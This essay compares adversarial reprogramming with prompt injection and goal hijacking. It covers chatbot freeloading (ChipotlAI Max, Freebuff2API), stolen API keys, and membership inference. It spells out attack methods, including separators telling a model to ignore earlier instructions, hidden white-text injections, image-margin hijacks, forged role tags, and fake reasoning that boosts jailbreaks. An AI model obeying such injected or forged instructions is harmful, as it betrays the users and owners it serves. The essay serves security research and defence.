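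Fullpath, the chatbot's supplier, confirmed part of the story in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023), which acknowledges that people got the chatbot to write a poem and a Python script. Horwitz reports that 99% of 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things failed, which leaves about 30 successes. Fullpath had an interest in reporting few successes and did not explain how it counted. The company added unspecified new measures, and the chatbot soon began turning away unrelated questions.

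In the most famous exchange, the chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar, but the dealership did not honour the deal. The customer had dictated the chatbot's answer, so this was not an example of free computation.

Amazon's case has better evidence because it does not depend on users' screenshots. In March 2026, social media posts showed its customer-service chatbot writing code and giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and one user recommended it as free access to Anthropic's Claude. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that the magazine reproduced the behaviour itself. On 24 March, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still answering off-topic questions.

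Accounts conflict over whether Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, answered a programming question. A screenshot that spread widely in March 2026 appeared to show it doing so. The version that CX Foundation cites was posted by the head of Docket, who had a commercial interest because the same article recommends his company for testing chatbots. Chipotle told CIO that the image was faked and that Pepper neither uses generative AI nor can write code. It did not answer CIO's follow-up questions.

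Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Chipotle's web page communicated with the company's chatbot, Pepper. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source programming tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. The tool could send requests directly to Pepper, without anyone typing into Chipotle's page. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its system to stop this, and CX Foundation also reports a fix.

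These accounts cannot all be right, since a chatbot that can't write code would be useless to a programming tool. The Chipotle case is probably real, because published software is harder to fake than a picture and a company has no need to block something that never worked. But it remains unproven, because Gizmodo relies mainly on the developers and describes no test of its own, and the claim can't be checked now that the chatbot has been fixed.

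People have also asked these chatbots general questions whose answers embarrassed the owner. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the software company Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. The harm came mainly from the answers rather than from the computing time they used.

Users only had to describe what they wanted in ordinary language, as with handwritten injections. CIO classes such use as prompt injection, and it amounts to goal hijacking when the owner has told the model to handle only customer service. The owner pays for an answer the user wants, as in the 2018 threat.

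### What it costs the owner

Language-model services usually charge by the token. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted by CIO, estimates that a normal question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short Python program uses more than 2,000, or roughly ten times as many. If 5% of conversations were such programming requests, they would use about a third of all tokens and make the bill 45% higher than if every conversation were ordinary. This is consistent with another analyst's estimate that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending.

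These percentages can sound alarming even when the sums are small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs 2 cents, so 10,000 of them would cost the owner $200. A programming tool connected to the chatbot would cost more because it sends many requests containing long files. The 5% is also an assumption, and neither CIO nor Gizmodo gives an actual loss for any company.

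Experts quoted by CIO disagree about how much such use matters. Nader Henein of Gartner says most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models, so extra questions cost them little. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that free versions soon run into usage limits, whereas company chatbots often have none. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke but caught on because programmers find AI tools unaffordable. A free version is therefore enough for an occasional question, but not for running a programming tool all day.

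Owners can also lose money to people who don't want the answers. In what CIO calls a "denial of wallet" attack, someone floods a pay-as-you-go chatbot with expensive requests just to run up the owner's bill.

### Free accounts, stolen accounts and resold access

When a shop's chatbot writes code, it is doing a job its owner did not offer. A larger trade supplies access to general-purpose models. These models do their ordinary job, but for people who have not paid the provider or have no right to use the account.

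*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that turn the free access meant for a provider's own website or app into a service that other programs can use. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026. Together they drew on 64 AI services, and just over half used the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

One of their examples, Freebuff2API, accepts requests in the format that OpenAI's paid interface uses, so existing programs can connect to it without changes. For each request, it uses an account's access token to open a session on the free plan of a programming assistant called Freebuff. It then forwards the request, which is marked as free use and looks to Freebuff like it came from one of its own users. When Freebuff answers, Freebuff2API passes the answer back to the program that made the request.

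Some projects also get around the limits on free use. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that Hou and colleagues traced, 304 allowed choosing or switching between several accounts, each with its own free allowance. Most of the services the study names are general assistants or programming tools, for which writing code is normal, though it also mentions ChipotlAI Max. The figures count software projects, not users or money lost.

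Account theft is a more familiar crime. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, attackers trick people into installing malware, such as a fake video game, that copies session tokens and API keys from the browser. A session token keeps a user logged in, and an API key gives a program lasting access. A thief with either one can use the account without the password, and the provider bills the owner.

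Such access can support other crimes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November 2026 that AI was making cyberattacks faster and cheaper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The buyers may well have paid the reseller, but they avoid dealing with the provider, which might refuse or ban them. Elsayed and colleagues had worried about attackers using models for purposes that providers forbid, but these attackers do so by buying access rather than by reprogramming a model.

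### Keeping a model to its job

Owners usually start by instructing the chatbot to stay on topic. Kale compares this instruction to a velvet rope because users can persuade the model to ignore it. Ian Jacobs of Opus Research, quoted by CX Foundation, recommends also enforcing the limit in the surrounding software, so that the product handles only matters such as orders, store information and loyalty points. Strict filters also block questions from real customers who phrase them unexpectedly.

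A company can go further and restrict the chatbot to approved answers, but someone has to write them. CX Foundation describes a bank whose 15,000 internal help articles were unusable for this purpose. The bank assigned 50 of its best service staff to rewrite the answers over three months.

Another option is to have a second model check each question, which adds cost and delay. Running the check while the first model prepares its answer reduces the delay, and running the second model on the company's own computers reduces the cost. Capping answer length costs less, but users can split a large request into small ones, and some legitimate questions need long answers. Kale prefers to monitor each session for signs that it is not a support conversation, such as unusually high token use.

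Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester suggests replacing the large model with a small one specialised in the company's business, which she calls the most expensive option. This removes most of the abilities freeloaders want. A model specialised in food ingredients, for example, can't write much Python. In theory, an attacker could still reprogram the small model, since the 2018 classifiers were reprogrammable even though they could do only one job. But a small model has little computation worth stealing, and the attacker would have to go back to training an adversarial program.

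Per-account usage limits work only if users can't easily get more accounts, and nearly a fifth of the routes in the freeloading study could switch between accounts. Providers' terms of use have not stopped freeloading either. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Including conditional restrictions, 57 restricted automated access and 50 restricted passing the service on to others.

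Enforcing such terms in court may be difficult. Chipotle's terms forbid altering its services except as needed for their intended purpose, and ChipotlAI Max plainly went beyond that purpose. But lawyers told Gizmodo that a conviction under the main US computer-crime law was highly unlikely, since the chatbot was open to the public and nobody had guessed a password. One compared using the chatbot this way to taking too many free samples of cheese. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, added that damages are hard to quantify when the costs are small. She saw more risk in Dezendorf's published instructions for repurposing other companies' chatbots, because they could help establish intent.

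Adversarial training is a weak defence for classifiers, but owners have other options. Returning only the top label gives an attacker less information, but honest customers lose the confidence scores. An owner could also look for customers whose images share a garish frame, though an attacker can hide it.

In every case, misuse is hard to prevent because the owner wants to keep the ability that others misuse. A web server has to check sums to receive messages, and a chatbot that can understand an unusual complaint can usually understand a request for code.

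### Finding out what a model was trained on

Attackers can use reprogramming to expose private information as well as to save computing time. *ReproMIA*, from March 2026, describes a way to perform *membership inference*, which means finding out whether a particular record, such as a text or a photograph, was in a model's training data. If a model was trained only on scans of patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's scan was in its training data would reveal that they had the disease.

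Models tend to respond slightly differently to examples they trained on, for instance with more confidence. In a large modern model, the difference is often too small to detect reliably. Older attacks only observe it, whereas *ReproMIA* learns an addition to the input that makes it bigger. The attacker looks for the pattern

$$\delta^\star=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(g(M(x\oplus\delta))-g(M(z\oplus\delta))\big)\Big],$$

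where $x$ is a record known to be in the training data of a model $M$ and $z$ is one known not to be. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for adding the pattern to the input, $g$ turns the model's output into a score, and $\phi$ is any smooth function that rises with the difference between the two scores.

Suppose a training record normally scores 0.52 and a record outside the training set scores 0.50. If the pattern changes these scores to 0.80 and 0.55, a cut-off of 0.70 separates them easily. The attacker can learn the pattern on a substitute model whose training data they know, then add it to the record they want to test, query the target and compare the score with the cut-off.

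The key measure is how many training records the attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1% of the records the model was not trained on. On average, *ReproMIA* improved on the next best method by 10.68% for language models and 12.40% for image generators. A developer can use the same technique to check a model for leaks before releasing it.

This is close to reprogramming in the 2018 sense, but it avoids the main weakness of the theft argument, which is that an attacker who wants to read digits can use many other networks instead. Only the target model, or a copy of it, contains traces of its training data.

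## How far reprogramming anticipated goal hijacking

Elsayed and colleagues published their attack four years before Perez and Ribeiro named goal hijacking, but there is little sign that one led to the other. Pasquini and colleagues trace prompt injection to handwritten inputs that people shared on social media. WARP, which does descend from reprogramming, became a tool for adapting models. If reprogramming anticipated goal hijacking, it did so only as a forecast, which could be right about attackers' aims but wrong about their methods.

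### The nine cases compared

"Owner" in the table means the model's owner. A dash means that the experiments leave the question open.

| Case | Access needed | Labelled examples | Form of the program | Works on other models | Who supplies the input | Who reads the output | Who is harmed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | Weights | Yes | Trained border | Failed in one small test | Attacker | Attacker | Owner, in theory | Function |
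| Text classifiers | Weights or returned labels | Yes | Table that replaces words | – | Attacker | Attacker | Owner, in theory | Function |
| Paid image services | Scores from queries | Yes | Trained border | After more training | Customer | Customer | Nobody | Function |
| Digit-reading networks | Weights | Yes | Trained border | – | Researcher | Researcher | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| Untrained networks | Weights | Yes | Border, blend or table | – | Researcher | Researcher | Nobody | Function |
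| Learned prompts | Usually weights | Yes | Vectors or pixels | Rarely | Owner or customer | Owner or customer | Nobody | Function |
| Optimised strings and images | Usually weights | Seldom | Tokens or pixels | Sometimes | Attacker and others | User or software | Usually the user | Either |
| Plain-language instructions | Text input | No | Sentences | Often | Attacker and others | User or software | Usually the user | Either |
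| Off-task chatbot use | Customer's interface | No | A request | Yes | Customer | Customer | Owner | Function |

In the first six cases, the attacker needs labelled examples because they are the only description of the new task the model receives. An attacker who can describe the task in words doesn't need examples, and in the last two cases doesn't need access to the model's weights either.

The first and last rows have the same supplier, reader and victim, although one attacker trains a border with gradients and the other types a question. But in indirect injection, the victim is usually a user who has no dealings with the attacker.

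### Four premises

The argument that reprogramming anticipated goal hijacking rests on four similarities. In both attacks, the attacker wants the model to perform a new task, the weights stay fixed, one reusable part of the input makes the model switch tasks, and that part arrives through the same channel as the data.

The definitions of adversarial reprogramming and prompt injection give the attacker very similar aims. Elsayed and colleagues wanted the model to perform "a task chosen by the attacker". Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define prompt injection as changing an application's data so that the application carries out an *injected task* instead of the user's *target task*. The attacker can choose any injected task. In one of their examples, a spam filter receives a social media post and returns a summary of a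 long document.

Their formula is less similar to reprogramming than the definition. Without an attack, the application returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$, where $f$ is the language model, $s^t$ the target instruction, $x^t$ the data, and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The attacker replaces $x^t$ with

$$\tilde x = x^t \oplus c \oplus s^e \oplus x^e,$$

where $c$ is a separator, such as a line break or an order to ignore earlier instructions, and $s^e$ and $x^e$ are the injected instruction and its data. Suppose a hiring manager asks whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming tool. The applicant adds white text to a white page, with "Print" as $s^e$ and "yes" as $x^e$. The attacker has fixed both parts in advance, so the injection produces one answer. To gain a function, the attacker has to write an instruction that refers to something outside $x^e$, such as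 the user's next email.

Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues measured this kind of hijack in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024). Goal hijacking originally meant making a model print a set phrase, and they widen the term to cover other tasks. In a white margin above each of 500 pictures, they wrote an order to ignore the previous instruction and do only the next task. For example, the user might ask for a description of a chair while the text in the margin told the model to name the colour of a ribbon. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did just the task in the margin and did it correctly.

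GPT-4V switched tasks on 17.0% of the pictures and answered 92.9% of those correctly, for a success rate of 15.8%. Google's Gemini reached 6.6%, and three open models stayed below 2%. These are 2023 models, so the rates are out of date, but the attacker gains the same thing as in reprogramming, a correct answer they did not have to know. The first premise therefore holds for goal hijacking in the broad sense, though not for the 2022 attacks with set phrases.

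Adversarial reprogramming and goal hijacking both leave the model's weights unchanged, which separates them from data poisoning. This similarity does little to show that reprogramming anticipated goal hijacking, because ordinary adversarial examples and ordinary questions to a chatbot also leave the weights unchanged.

The two attacks are better compared by what they reuse. In reprogramming, one border works for every picture in a task, but the attacker needs a new border for each new task. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the attacker can keep the same separator $c$ when the task changes. Some hijacks reuse nothing, as when Levi and Neumann searched for new words for each system prompt.

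The shared channel is the strongest of the four. An ImageNet classifier receives one array of pixels, with nothing to mark where the border ends and the picture begins. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, and Pasquini and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the lack of a clear boundary between data and instructions in that sequence. In 2021, before anyone had named goal hijacking, Hambardzumyan and colleagues described language models as "a shared space for both program and data". They were explaining why reprogramming should work well on text, but their description also fits the weakness that attackers later used.

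However, a chatbot's owner intends some of the input to work as a program, so the owner has to make the model follow instructions in some text but not in other text. This problem did not arise in 2018, because the owner of an image classifier never meant any part of the input to be a program.

### The warning about assistants

Elsayed and colleagues anticipated the harm of goal hijacking well. They listed "repurposing of AI-driven assistants into spies or spam bots" among the possible consequences of their attack, and five years later, the injections that Greshake and colleagues tested made assistants act as both.

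Elsayed and colleagues had imagined attackers chaining simple operations in a recurrent network, but the attackers who redirected AI assistants did so by writing to them in English.

### One formula for borders, soft prompts and sentences

The most ambitious case for continuity comes from the 2025 survey by Ye and colleagues. It treats model reprogramming, prompt tuning and written instructions as settings of a single scheme:

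$$f'(x) = O_\omega\big(f(I_{\lambda,\tau,\ell}(x, c))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the frozen model, $I$ changes the input, and $O_\omega$ converts the output into an answer. The letter $c$ now stands for context, such as instructions or worked examples. The remaining symbols are choices that the user makes:

- $\lambda$ is the added material, which the user either learns or writes by hand;
- $\ell$ is the place where it enters: the raw input, the embeddings or a deeper layer;
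- $\tau$ is the way it combines with the input: by addition, by joining, or through a function;
- $\omega$ is the output mapping, which may be a table, a trained layer, a rule for extracting the answer, or nothing at all.

The square-counting border is learned, is added to the raw input, and needs a table to map the model's outputs to answers. A soft prompt is also learned, but it is joined to the text at the embeddings and often needs no mapping when the model writes text. A written instruction is fixed, is joined to the raw input, and may also need no mapping. The same formula describes all three with different settings. The survey also applies the scheme to worked examples in a prompt and to *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the examples include reasoning steps that the model imitates.

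On this view, the sensitivity that makes adversarial examples possible also lets people redirect a model to useful tasks. Ye and colleagues list prompt injection among the resulting security problems. If they are right, goal hijacking is reprogramming with a handwritten $\lambda$, and the 2018 paper discovered the general phenomenon through an awkward special case.

The formula makes it easier to see what two methods have in common, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from a legitimate request. A user who asks a translation app to translate a page and an attacker who hides "summarise this instead" in that page both supply handwritten text at the raw input. The formula has no symbol for who supplied $\lambda$ or whether they were entitled to.

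The survey's definition of reprogrammability, the capacity of a fixed network to take on "tasks outside its original training task", is also hard to apply to chat models. Counting squares is outside an ImageNet classifier's training task, but developers train chat models to follow instructions, so summarising a page on request is within theirs. The definition covers such requests only if the "original task" means predicting the next token, but then it also covers nearly everything people do with a chatbot.

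The unified view also implies that larger models are easier to redirect, a prediction that has not held up well. The survey suggests that sensitivity to prompts is a small constant $\epsilon$ below some model size $S$, and $\beta\log(|f|/S)$ above it, where $|f|$ is the model's size and $\beta$ a scaling factor. This formula can only be a rough sketch, because it gives zero for a model exactly at the threshold, less than for smaller models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* also warned in 2023 that better instruction-following makes larger models more open to injection. The 2026 competition and benchmark results showed no clear trend of that kind. Sensitivity to instructions may well grow with size, but developers can train a model to be selective about whose instructions it follows.

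### Labels that only the attacker can decode

If a reprogrammed classifier outputs "white shark", the answer means three squares only to someone with the table that maps labels to counts. The attacker must therefore both supply the picture and receive the reply. A hijacked assistant's output can be understood without a table. In the threat model of Liu and colleagues, the attacker controls only the data, and the application returns its answer to the user, so a dishonest job applicant doesn't need to receive the "yes" that the hiring manager reads.

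A defender of the analogy could answer that this difference comes from the output format and would shrink if a classifier's labels triggered actions. For example, if a website deletes every picture that its filter labels "gore", an attacker could train a border that triggers the label whenever a picture contains three squares. The output would then affect other people without any decoding. This is possible in principle, but none of the reprogramming experiments did it. The original meanings of the labels were irrelevant in those experiments, but an attacker who wants to affect other people has to take them into account.

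The difference also affects what a defender can detect. One defence that Liu and colleagues tested checks whether a reply is a valid answer to the target task. This should catch a spam filter that returns a summary, but it can't catch a reprogrammed classifier, because all its outputs are valid labels. It also can't catch an applicant who changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", since both are valid answers.

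### An accident and an ability

Adversarial reprogramming can use a coloured border to make an ImageNet network read digits, a task it was never trained to do. The border exploits responses that the network happens to have, and Englert and Lazić found enough of these to reprogram networks with random weights. A hijacking instruction, by contrast, relies on abilities that developers worked to produce. Across the five models that Kimura and colleagues tested, success at hijacking correlated at 0.86 with accuracy at reading text in images. The open models mostly resisted the instructions, apparently because they read them poorly. Five models are too few to separate the effect of reading from that of other strengths, but the same instructions also worked more often when the team supplied them as text.

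Unlike reprogramming, prompt injection relies on a model's trained ability to follow instructions. But it also relies on an error that no developer wanted, in which the model mistakes who is speaking and obeys a stranger's instructions in a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models partly infer a text's source from how it sounds, which is as much an accident of training as anything in the 2018 experiments.

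### Gradients, queries and sentences

More people can carry out goal hijacking than adversarial reprogramming. Training an adversarial program takes gradients or thousands of queries, whereas hijacking, as Perez and Ribeiro point out, takes only trial and error with simple phrases.

Optimised inputs and plain English instructions also differ in how well they transfer between models. According to the survey by Ye and colleagues, a prompt optimised for one language model rarely works well on another, even one of similar size or from the same family. A border or a soft prompt depends on one particular set of weights. Models that have learned English interpret an English sentence in roughly the same way, so an attacker can write one without knowing which model will process it.

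Adversarial reprogramming was a poor guide to the means of goal hijacking. A company that followed the 2018 paper would have kept its weights secret, returned as little information as possible, and watched for thousands of near-identical queries. These measures make sense against adversarial programs, but they would hardly have hindered someone who pasted one sentence into a web page.

### Three hard cases

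These differences suggest classifying cases that have features of both attacks by the part of the input that specifies the new task. If that part is a pattern that someone had to fit to the model, the case is reprogramming. If it is a description that the model can follow, and it displaces a task that someone else set, the case is goal hijacking.

In a Neural Exec attack, the learned trigger resembles an adversarial program, but the readable instruction specifies the task, so the attack counts as goal hijacking.

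The triggers' contents support this. Pasquini and colleagues barred their search from using the special markers that open an instruction in a model's chat format. The search still often found near-copies, such as misspelled versions of Mistral's marker or a variant of the heading that OpenChat places before a user's message. When the search started from a handwritten order to ignore earlier instructions, some results kept its meaning in garbled wording. At least some triggers thus seem to work by imitating a sign of authority, which the border around the squares could not do.

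A soft prompt can instead start from a written one. In one set of experiments, Hambardzumyan and colleagues started training from a template that had the first sentence in quotation marks, then a question mark, the gap for the answer, and the second sentence if there was one. The average score was 82.7, against 82.1 for a prompt whose eight learned embeddings started from blanks. The gain was larger on some tasks with few examples. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose from 72.9 to 80.1.

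The template consisted of punctuation and was the same for every task, so it could not have specified which task to do. The training examples specified the task, and training on them produced a set of vectors fitted to one model. This is reprogramming with a good starting point. The team's experiments with 32 examples are closer to the boundary between reprogramming and instruction, because they started from human-written prompts that expressed the task in words. If the written prompt already works without training, the learned vectors only refine an instruction. Neither version is a hijack, since neither displaces anyone's task against their will.

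A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for code plays the same role as the attacker in the 2018 threat. *Mondrian (2023)*, a paper on an attack meant to make language models cheaper to use, notes that black-box reprogramming would let an attacker build a "pseudo API", a service of their own that relies on the model behind someone else's service. ChipotlAI Max's developers say they built it this way.

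By the test above, though, the customer has not reprogrammed the model, because the model can already write code and the request specifies what to write. The request is goal hijacking only if the owner had told the model to stay on topic. Otherwise, it overrides no instruction and is only parasitic computation. Parasitic computation, the first danger that Elsayed and colleagues named, therefore occurred without the technique they had invented.

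### Robustness or authority

Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to photographs, but it made no real difference to how well a reprogrammed network read digits. This suggests that resistance to small changes does not stop an attacker from changing a network's task.

In the 2018 experiments, the attacker supplied every pixel. There was no second source of input, so ranking sources could not have helped. The experiments therefore rule out only one narrow kind of robustness, and do not show that injection is a problem of authority, meaning that the model fails to give each source of text the influence it should have.

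The best argument for treating injection as a robustness problem is that a neural network has to learn any ranking of sources it uses, so an attacker can search for inputs that defeat the ranking, just as they search for inputs that defeat a classifier. Nasr and colleagues did this with an automated search against a Meta-SecAlign model, even though its developers had trained it to resist injection. Training against a wide range of attacks has also worked fairly well, judging by the low attack success rates Anthropic reports for its newest models. On this view, the 2018 defence failed because it covered too few kinds of input, and the remedy is to cover more.

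Those who favour the authority view can reply that robustness requires a right answer for each text, while the right answer to a command may depend on who gives it. A model should obey "Send me the file" when it comes from the user but not when it comes from a web page. If the model learns to distrust those words, it will also fail the user who means them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that such training lets the model, rather than people, decide what to allow. They add that a model trained to recognise known attacks has to learn each new one separately.

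Their experiments are the best evidence for the authority view. The team wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the different tags that mark sources for a chat model, then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The team then labelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

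To connect this with attacks, the team placed the same command to send out a secret file inside 212 different templates, some of which just labeled the text that followed as the user's, and ran 1,000 attempts. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored least like user text on the probe, and 70% of the time when it scored most like user text.

In a second experiment, the team added fake reasoning to harmful requests, imitating the style of the model's own private reasoning. About 61% of these attacks succeeded. When another model reworded the fake reasoning to change its style but kept its argument, the rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models responded to who appeared to have written the reasoning rather than to the quality of the argument.

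Robustness researchers could fairly reply that the error may still belong to their field, even if the experiments located it. The tags were present and correct, but the models gave more weight to features that an attacker can forge, and reliance on misleading features is a familiar subject of robustness research. The evidence is also limited because the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a template that makes a command sound like a user's may also make it clearer or more urgent.

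The two views are compatible if they answer different questions. Authority defines what the model should do, since only the source of "send me the file" determines whether it is a command or a piece of data. Developers need that definition to know what behaviour to train for. Robustness describes how reliably a trained model behaves that way when someone is trying to deceive it. A model that lacks it will break the rule when given a forged tag or a familiar tone of voice.

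This affects the choice of defences. Liu and colleagues tested ten, some of which suit attacks that depend on exact patterns. One flags statistically improbable text, and another rewords the data before the model reads it. Both should work better against a gibberish trigger than against a plain sentence, which looks ordinary and can keep its meaning when reworded. The team found none of the ten sufficient. Kimura and colleagues tried telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image and answer only the user. That one sentence cut successful hijacks from 15.8% to 1.8%, but the model still had to choose which of two instructions to follow from a single stream of input.

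Software outside the model can limit what a hijacked assistant does, even when the model has mistaken a web page for its user. For example, it can refuse to send a file unless the user has confirmed it. This rule would not help a shop whose customer asks its assistant for code, because the customer really is the user. The shop has to decide which requests to serve.
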